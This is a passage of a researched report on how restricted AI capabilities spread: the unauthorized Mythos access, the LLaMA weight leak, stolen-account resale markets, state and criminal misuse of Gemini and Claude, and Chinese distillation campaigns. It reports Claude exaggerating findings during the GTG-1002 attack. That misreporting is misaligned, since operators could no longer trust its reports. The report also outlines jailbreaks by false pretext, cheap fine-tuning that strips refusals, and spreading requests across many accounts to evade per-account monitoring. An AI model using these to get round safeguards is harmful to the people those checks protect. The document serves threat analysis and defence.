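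Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group also kept to simple tasks so that Anthropic would not notice it and shut it out. This makes the claim of harmless use during those two weeks more believable, but less reassuring about what the members would have done if they had felt safe. Anthropic could settle whether the use was harmless from its records, since Olejnik says it can log and track how people use its models. Anthropic publicly described the matter as "a report", which suggests it may have learned of the intrusion from Bloomberg rather than from those logs.

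Glasswing's members used the model to search for software flaws while the intruders, if the source told the truth, used the same model to build websites. By that account, this wasn't simultaneous exploitation, but the access itself doesn't seem to have prevented the intruders from searching for flaws too.

Lindner went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have too. He offered no evidence beyond that inference. Assuming China had access is reasonable for planning, since a state has more skill and patience than hobbyists, but the inference doesn't establish that it did.

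### LLaMA's week of restricted release

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. It reviewed researchers' applications case by case and gave those it approved the weights, under a licence that banned commercial use, rather than access to a hosted model. On March 3, seven days after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files, as Vincent (2023) reported in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

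Meta asked websites to take copies down. This had little effect because the link led to a peer-to-peer network, in which people who download a file also pass it on to others. Copying was easy too. The four versions have about 117 billion parameters between them, and at two bytes each they take up about 235 gigabytes. For a file of *S* bytes and a connection of *B* bits per second, the download time is

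*T* = 8*S*/*B*,

which is a little over five hours at 100 megabits per second. By mid-March a programmer had released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained that version to follow instructions for less than $600.

The LLaMA leak gave attackers little new ability. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, but GPT-3 dated from 2020 and OpenAI already sold access to it. The leak did let people run a model of roughly that standard with nobody monitoring them. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023, so the leak mattered less after a few months.

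Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked LLaMA, though an approved recipient is the obvious suspect. In January 2024, by contrast, the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. As with Mythos Preview, someone trusted by the developer or its customer passed the model on, but in Mistral's case that person had the model's files.

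### What the developer loses with the files

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can refuse service at the account check without the user's cooperation.

A developer can also withdraw access to a model from one customer and not another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access after the US export order in June, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Access to the later Mythos 5 was similarly selective in October, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

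Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without an account that the developer could close or logs that it could read. The developer can release a better version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Refusal training is the only one of the usual safeguards that comes with the files, because it changed the weights themselves.

Hardware limits who can use a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about a terabyte, so it needs a server with around eight high-end AI chips. That rules out most home users, but a criminal group can rent such a server by the hour, and a state can own thousands.

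### How quickly refusals come off

LLaMA had almost no safeguards to remove, since Meta had not trained it to refuse requests. Meta did train the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse, but *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that further training on a single graphics chip, for less than $200, could reverse this. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. Some jailbreaks make a model much less accurate, so someone who has the weights may get better answers than someone who must jailbreak a hosted copy.

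Modified versions of open-weight models now appear soon after release. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, and within about two weeks the researcher Jack Morris had released a version of the smaller one with much of its safety behaviour removed. The work itself can take less time, because those two weeks included deciding to do it, experimenting and publishing the result. An attacker with a tested method could start on the day of release.

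Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber misuse. Wallace and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. How dangerous an open-weight model is without safeguards depends on its underlying ability, so developers can responsibly publish some weights and not others.

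A developer can also try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such texts, far more than it usually takes to remove refusals. It could still use dangerous information in the prompt. The approach also seems harder to apply to cybersecurity, because a model trained without information about software flaws would be bad at programming.

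### Who could steal frontier weights

Meta and Mistral had given their weights to outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models to themselves, so a leak would probably require a theft. The fullest public study of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It identifies 38 ways to steal a developer's weights and sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation.

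| Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicate or malicious insider | About ten professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state cyber agency, ordinary operation | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
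| Leading state cyber agency, top priority | About 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND matches each class of attacker with a level of security that would probably stop it. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach the highest level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer might therefore protect its weights from criminal gangs but still lose them to a government determined to steal them.

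The Mythos leak is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights. The group had few resources, but it also had a contractor's permission, which most outsiders lack. Using a hosted model also takes only ordinary web requests, while copying its weights means moving an enormous amount of data out of the developer's network unnoticed. A developer can slow this by limiting outgoing traffic, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do so. If a thief can send only 10 megabits per second without setting off an alarm, a terabyte of weights takes more than nine days to copy.

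No developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 warns that states or insiders could obtain information about its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the risks include people seeking jobs at Anthropic under false identities or putting pressure on existing staff. CBS News mentions no actual theft. This is mild evidence that Anthropic knew of none, because a company selling shares has a strong legal reason to disclose such a loss. However, a state that stole the weights successfully would keep quiet, and the developer might not know.

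### How long a capability stays exclusive

Even with perfect security, a capability stays exclusive only until someone else builds a model that has it. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both estimates fall within the four-to-eight-month range in AISI's earlier report.

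If *L* is this lag, *T*<sub>leak</sub> the time until a leak and *T*<sub>rival</sub> the time until another company offers the same ability, a restriction keeps the capability exclusive for at most

*T* = min(*L*, *T*<sub>leak</sub>, *T*<sub>rival</sub>).

For Mythos Preview, a lag of four to seven months would have brought open-weight models to its level between early August and early November 2026. This projection is rough because matching an unusually capable model may take longer than the average lag, and an open-weight model that catches up on standard tests may still fail at the hardest tasks. Only a direct comparison of how well the models find unknown flaws could show whether one has caught up.

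Competing companies moved faster. Tech Brew notes that OpenAI had a restricted cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview appeared. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, matched Mythos in AISI's simulated attacks that spring. Anyone who wanted to use it for harm still had to get past its safeguards, which AISI's experts did in six hours. People who could do the same therefore had similar abilities within weeks, but attackers who needed a model that anyone could run without safeguards had to wait longer.

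A weight leak would remove most of the remaining protection at once. Suppose open-weight models catch up after 120 days, and the restricted model's weights leak after a week, as LLaMA's did. Every attacker with enough hardware then gets the capability 113 days earlier. The Discord group's access lasted at least 14 days, but it was limited to one party and Anthropic could end it. Two weeks is still a long time to have access to a model that can write exploits overnight, and any flaw the group had found would have remained useful until someone repaired it.

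A four-month delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May, according to IBTimes UK. But those flaws still had to be fixed, and organisations outside Glasswing depended on others to find and fix the flaws in the software they used. FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge* reports that the FBI's Todd Hemmen said in July that the bureau had not yet seen attackers use such capabilities at scale, but expected to.

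## Criminal and state groups using the same commercial models

Members of a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold their access to AI models, along with tools for defeating the models' safeguards. This is the clearest documented case of many people using the same method. The hobbyists who reached Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, apparently kept their access within a small group.

### Storm-2139

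Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how members of a cybercrime network collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for accessing OpenAI's models. The members changed what the services would produce and then, Claims Journal (2025) reports, sold access to other malicious groups with instructions for making harmful content.

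Microsoft divides the Storm-2139 network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. Users produced the content, mostly sexual images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. Users did not need a stolen login or any skill at defeating safeguards. In effect, Storm-2139 sold the kind of shared jailbreak that worried Clymer and colleagues, though for only one kind of content.

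Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam as the main developers of the tools. It had also identified members in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft does not say how many people used the tools. One email to its lawyers describes a service with more than 3,500 users, but that number is only an allegation, because Microsoft says several such emails came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

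Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court let it seize a website that the network relied on, and Microsoft named the four developers in an amended complaint in February 2025. Members of the network reacted by speculating about who the defendants were, accusing one another and posting personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Selling through a central website had made the method easy to spread, but it also gave Microsoft a single place to disrupt it. People who knew how the tools worked still had that knowledge after the seizure, and Microsoft concedes that "no disruption is complete in one day".

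Nearly all of this comes from Microsoft, a party to the lawsuit. The case also involves abusive images, which seriously harm the people shown but give a state or a ransomware gang no new means of attack. Although the case is good evidence of how a method spreads, it is weak evidence of what would happen if the method unlocked something more powerful.

### Markets for stolen access

By 2026 other sellers had divided the work in a similar way. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation that Pillar Security uncovered between December 2025 and January 2026. One part searched the internet for poorly protected AI systems, another tested them, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. Pillar's decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day.

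Other sellers offered larger discounts. In August 2026, researchers at the identity-security company Okta described a service called Poison Claude, which charged 5% to 15% of Anthropic's official price. The service said it did this by opening accounts that came with free credit. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that a configuration error revealed 881 users, 872 of them active. Many may have had no criminal purpose, because such services also attract people who want a lower price or live where the models are unavailable. Users also take a risk, since the operator can read every prompt and may secretly supply a cheaper model.

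Sellers who use stolen keys pass the cost to the victim, because a key is a code that lets a program send requests to a model at the key owner's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, which advertises unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The official price was therefore almost $2 a call, so $60 would pay for only about 30 calls.

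Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys. Some other sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks an account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. Customers can therefore keep their access to the model even if a developer or victim shuts one account within hours.

Resale mainly defeats account checks and monitoring. The model's refusal training and any classifiers the developer runs on the reseller's accounts still apply. If a criminal sends 1,000 suspicious requests through a reseller that spreads them evenly over 100 accounts, each account shows only ten, mixed with other customers' requests. A developer that examines accounts one at a time may miss the pattern. Google recommends also looking for network traffic typical of the software resellers use to combine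 accounts.

The advertised models these reports name, such as Claude Opus 4.8, were available to ordinary customers. None of the reports describes a market selling Mythos 5 or another restricted model. A key stolen from one of Anthropic's approved partners would be more dangerous than the keys in these cases, because it might come with fewer safeguards as well as a false identity.

Demand for AI accounts seems to be growing. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that Google found sharp increases in both buyers and sellers of these accounts on the underground forums it watches, and that the average price more than doubled during 2026. Part of the price increase could come from newer models costing more.

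State-linked groups want the same kind of access. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a Chinese group, UNC5673, that used software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Another, UNC6201, tried to automate the registration of premium accounts. AI companies that copy competitors' models have also used large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

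### Who used the same models

Google's reports give the best view of several groups using the same model, because they name the groups and describe what each one did. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. It reports that groups linked to three governments used Gemini and that a criminal service ran partly on it.

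Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a similar mix of criminal and state groups using Claude. The table combines both accounts. The codes are security companies' labels for hacking groups.

| Model and period | Group | Link | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, late 2025 | APT31 | China | Analysing software flaws and planning tests against particular US targets |
| Gemini, late 2025 | UNC795 | China | Correcting code and researching intrusions, several days a week |
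| Gemini, late 2025 | APT41 | China | Understanding hacking tools, translating code and fixing errors |
| Gemini, late 2025 | Temp.HEX | China | Collecting information on people, including targets in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations |
| Gemini, late 2025 | APT42 | Iran | Finding email addresses, inventing false identities and developing malware |
| Gemini, late 2025 | UNC2970 | North Korea | Researching defence companies, jobs and salaries to impersonate recruiters |
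| Gemini, late 2025 | UNC6418 | Unknown | Looking for email addresses and login details before a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector |
| Gemini, late 2025 | Xanthorox | Criminal service | Powering a paid tool advertised for malware and phishing |
| Claude, 2025 | Unnamed espionage group | China | Supporting a long campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure |
| Claude, 2025 | Remote IT workers | North Korea | Obtaining and keeping jobs under false identities |
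| Claude, 2025 | Extortion operation | Criminal | Stealing data from at least 17 organisations and preparing ransom demands |

Some of these groups meet the test for simultaneous exploitation. APT31, working for China, and APT42, working for Iran, both used Gemini to research ways of exploiting software. APT42, UNC2970 and Temp.HEX used it to research people or organisations they might target.

Most of the abilities these groups shared were ones that Google sold to everyone. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in February that it had not seen state hackers or propaganda groups achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI. OpenAI similarly reported in October 2025 that Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-language groups using ChatGPT to help with malware or phishing were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. On this evidence, many hostile groups use the same models at the same time,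 but each usually gains only modest capability.

Modest gains can still matter. Security staff used to recognise many phishing messages by their poor grammar, and translating with Gemini removes that clue. The Iranian and North Korean groups both needed messages that sounded natural to foreign readers. They could probably have produced them with another company's model too.

By May 2026 there was a sign of larger gains. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals planning a joint operation had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit. It doesn't think the model was Gemini and hasn't named another.

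### What GTG-1002 did with Claude

The most detailed public account of a single group is Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign it detected that September. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

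The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, and most of the attempted break-ins failed. If the "handful" of successes means four, the group got into about 13% of its targets. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings, claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Outside researchers criticised the report soon after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can use to look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from a model than everyone else does. Critics also pointed out that the group relied on ordinary open-source hacking tools and had few successes.

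The missing traces are the most serious of these problems. Without them, outsiders can't confirm that the group was Chinese, and they can't measure Claude's share of the work from what the victims saw. Anthropic had a commercial reason to present its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective. But it also admitted that a hostile state had misused its product, which a company is unlikely to invent for publicity. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it, but the figure of 80% to 90% for Claude's share is the company's own estimate. The use of ordinary tools is weak evidence against the report, because Anthropic claimed only that a model could operate them with little human help.

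Later cases make that degree of automation more believable. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker, probably seeking money, who used an AI coding chatbot in the second quarter of 2026 to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of login details in under six hours. However, Google said in September that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which people made the main decisions.

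Google's position changed in November. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the company had found a system on an exposed server that searched for software flaws and exploited them without human involvement. It could use several models, including frontier ones and others running locally. If one company closes the attacker's account, the system can send the work to another model.

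### How many groups needed a jailbreak

A developer's best response depends on whether a group uses somebody else's jailbreak, finds its own or doesn't need one. The counts below cover Storm-2139, GTG-1002 and the hacking groups, malware and criminal services that Google describes as using Gemini in its reports of November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. Each counts once, even if several reports mention it. The counts leave out propaganda campaigns and cases where Google says little about how the group used the model.

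| Pattern | Cases | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Shared jailbreak | 2 | Storm-2139 and Xanthorox |
| Apparently separate jailbreaks or attempts | 7 | GTG-1002, APT31, UNC2814, TEMP.Zagros, an unnamed Chinese group, the PROMPTSPY malware and a campaign that placed malicious instructions on several chatbots |
| Use with no reported jailbreak | 12 | APT27, APT41, APT42, Temp.HEX, UNC795, UNC1069, UNC2970, UNC4899, UNC6418, a second unnamed Chinese group, and the PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE malware |

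The evidence of sharing is stronger for Storm-2139, because Microsoft described its sellers and users separately. Xanthorox's operator advertised a private model, but Google found that the service ran on jailbroken commercial models, including Gemini. Its customers would have shared whatever jailbreak the operator used, though Google doesn't say how many customers there were. Google disabled the accounts it had identified behind the service, which would have affected all the customers at once.

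The seven cases in the middle row include attempts as well as successes. The sources clearly describe a model giving harmful help in three of them: GTG-1002, the unnamed Chinese group and the chatbot campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) gives the best evidence that groups discovered ways around refusals separately. After Gemini refused their requests, the unnamed Chinese group and TEMP.Zagros, which works for Iran, both tried false explanations. Their explanations differed, so they probably didn't learn them from a common source. APT31 and UNC2814, both Chinese, used explanations that were more alike and could have copied each other or somebody else.

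The groups could plausibly have found their jailbreaks separately, because inventing a false explanation for a request takes little research. This also fits FAR.AI's finding that some models have many working jailbreaks. Google says it strengthened its classifiers and the model after these cases.

Ordinary use accounts for 12 of the 21 cases. UNC795 shows why a group might be satisfied with it. Gemini refused the group's requests for prohibited capabilities, but the group kept using Gemini several days a week for help with code and research. Much of that help is also useful to an honest programmer. While running, the malware HONESTCUE requests code from Gemini, and Google thinks those requests would not seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where they came from.

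Better protection against jailbreaks would do little about those 12. A developer can close the accounts, as Google did, but a determined group may come back, as APT42 seems to have done. Google had disabled accounts belonging to APT42 by November 2025 and reported further action against the group in February 2026. In September, ynet's *גוגל* reported that APT42 had expanded its use of language models, including Gemini, and Google mentioned the group's use of Gemini again in November.

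### What the threat reports can't establish

The counts depend on what the developers noticed and chose to publish. Google can study requests to Gemini but not private conversations with Claude. Some attackers divide their work among several developers' models. For example, Help Net Security reported that a Chinese group used a single tool to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Each developer would have seen only part of the operation and might have judged that part harmless.

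The developers also use different names for groups. GTG-1002 could be one of the Chinese groups in Google's reports, but there isn't enough public information to tell. Even within Google's list, UNC5673 overlaps with Temp.HEX. The reports may therefore cover fewer separate groups than they name. The total number of groups could also be higher than the number of names, since the reports leave out undetected groups.

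Careless attackers are probably easier to catch. TEMP.Zagros gave Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's wider operation. A more careful group might never reveal who it is. Failed jailbreak attempts also produce refusals that a developer can look for, while successful ones may resemble ordinary work. For both reasons, the published cases may make attackers look less capable than they are.

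The reports usually date a group's activity only to a quarter or longer, but some overlap is almost certain. If UNC795 used Gemini on three random days a week and another group used it on ten random days that quarter, the chance that they never used it on the same day would be

(4/7)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.4%.

None of Google's reports contains evidence that the state groups using Gemini worked together or passed jailbreaks to each other, and being active on the same day doesn't show that they did. The only documented coordination around a shared method is between sellers and buyers in networks like Storm-2139.

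Developers rarely report how long a group had been using a model before they acted against it. Anthropic, for example, closed GTG-1002's accounts over ten days, but that period began only when it detected the group. Google says it disabled accounts but doesn't say when they were opened. Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate how long two hostile groups had the same capability before either lost it.

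Some groups also use open-weight models where no developer can monitor them. Google found that APT28, which works for the Russian government, used malware against Ukraine that queried an open-weight Qwen model through the hosting company Hugging Face. UNC6508, a Chinese group, breaks into organisations' cloud systems and, ynet reports, runs open-weight models there at the victims' expense.

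## Rival laboratories copying a model through its answers

Alibaba, which made the Qwen model that Russia's APT28 queried, is one of several Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of training their own models on Claude's answers. This practice, called distillation, seldom needs a jailbreak, but it can spread a capability further than a jailbreak does because whoever collects the answers ends up with their own model.

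### From accounts to a trained copy

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories get access through resellers, who open accounts with false identities and stolen cards or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Some laboratories instead buy saved conversations from resellers, who often record them without telling their customers.

The laboratory then picks the skills it wants to copy and uses a program to send prompts that draw on them in bulk and save the answers. The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because this shows how to reach the result. Developers usually hide or summarise this reasoning, and much of the contest between distillers and developers is over access to it.

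Finally, the laboratory throws out bad answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is a prompt and *y<sub>i</sub>* the stronger model's answer, the training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*),

where *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the student would write that answer itself. An answer the student gives a 1% chance adds 4.6 to the sum, and one it gives a 50% chance adds only 0.7, so the student improves its score by becoming more likely to write what the stronger model wrote. A laboratory can also have the stronger model grade the student's attempts, and train the student to earn better grades.

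An outsider gains less from distilling a model than its developer would. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published on February 23, 2026, explains that a company distilling its own model can train the new model on the original's internal activity, while an outsider sees only the output. How much the new model learns depends partly on how many answers the outsider obtains and how much computing power it has for training. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review concludes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model, but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

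Closing a rival laboratory's accounts stops it from collecting new answers, but it keeps the ones it already has and can train later models on them. If it publishes the weights of a model trained on the answers, as Chinese companies often do, the skills reach people who never had an account with the original developer.

### The allegations of February 2026

On the day the Forum published its paper, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said the companies had made more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

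| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not published | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers to satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | Reasoning and tool use over long tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not published | Coding over long tasks, using and coordinating tools |

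Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic hasn't released the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions or the counts.

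When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It already had accounts, prompts and software in place and had little to change except which model they addressed, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak has to start work when a model appears.

The 24 hours measure how soon collection began. A finished copy would have taken longer, though Anthropic doesn't say how much. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and writes that it could follow the process through to the launch, so detection evidently didn't prevent the release.

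### Why a limit on volume isn't enough

Sixteen and a half million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 690 per account. A programmer who works with Claude all day could send that many within a few weeks. Anthropic didn't publish how long the campaigns lasted, but if they lasted 90 days, the average account sent fewer than eight requests a day. Use varied widely between accounts, though. If Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts means 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each.

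Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives enough detail to calculate daily rates for four later campaigns. The Zhipu row assumes that its two figures cover the same ten days.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, processing Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
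| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would have stopped most of Alibaba's and Zhipu's traffic and, if the load was spread evenly, none of Xiaomi's or Moonshot's. It would also have annoyed Anthropic's busiest legitimate customers. A distiller can respond by adding accounts. Sending *V* exchanges a day under a limit of *c* per account takes *V*/*c* accounts, or 30,000 for Alibaba's peak. One reseller network already had more than 20,000 accounts in February. By October Anthropic was describing networks with hundreds of thousands, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

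Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them all, because banning them individually had little effect. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts are connected. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

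### More companies and larger campaigns

OpenAI had made similar accusations in a memo to a US House committee eleven days before Anthropic's. According to The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and that the employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood listed Google and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese competitors of the same practice. Google had earlier stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives fear of distillation as a likely reason.

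That spring, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. This helps against distillers that spread their requests across several companies. The Forum's paper acknowledges that every method it describes also has innocent uses. It does not identify any company as a distiller and contains no measurements.

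By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July, over eleven times MiniMax's total in the February report. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

These campaigns overlapped in July, when Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all collecting answers from Claude. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic's attributions are right, competing companies were exploiting the same model at once, on a far larger scale than the criminal and state groups are known to have done, though they mostly exploited skills that any Claude customer can buy.

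According to Anthropic, two of the companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and saved the exchanges for training. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had Claude analyse video surveillance of an individual while believing they were using Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. A state user can evidently use a restricted American model without intending to or knowing it.

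Zhipu's campaign is more worrying because the company sought solutions to hacking exercises. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers built these exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to have Fable 5 solve them. Fable 5's cyber safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu gave up on that model. Its employees switched to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They chose these two models expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. FAR.AI had predicted that an attacker refused by one model would try another, and Anthropic's account describes a well-funded company doing so.

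On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation since at least late 2024. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's report. This overlap adds some weight to the allegations, but less than clearly separate evidence would, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them.

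### What the defences achieved

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with classifiers that detect distillation attempts as well as requests about dangerous subjects. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This protects whatever Fable 5 can do that Opus 4.8 can't. It does less to protect Claude as a whole, because Opus 4.8 was also worth copying, and Zhipu was collecting Opus 4.8's reasoning that same month.

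Later changes concentrated on Claude's reasoning. Claude now summarises it, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction that stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping Claude's encrypted reasoning attached. It first applied only to accounts opened on or after August 31, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and then to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the programming interface. Some honest developers had to rewrite their software, because editing a conversation has legitimate uses, such as shortening a long one.

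On October 12, Anthropic said that its new measures had reduced the amount of data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% and tens of thousands of banned accounts, some of them banned within two hours of a campaign's start. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and now charges for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated probing expensive.

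Even with such a large reduction, a big campaign could still collect many exchanges. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million would leave 15 million, nearly as many as the February report attributed to all three companies together. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times the number that report attributed to DeepSeek. A campaign running at Alibaba's peak rate could also collect 250,000 exchanges before a two-hour response stopped it. Anthropic says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences, and it expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

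Some distillers seem to have switched to a different model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this claim rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published records to support it. OpenAI had announced on September 30 that it had disrupted a campaign that began in July and involved more than 15,000 users, and that it had linked a core group of them to people at Moonshot.

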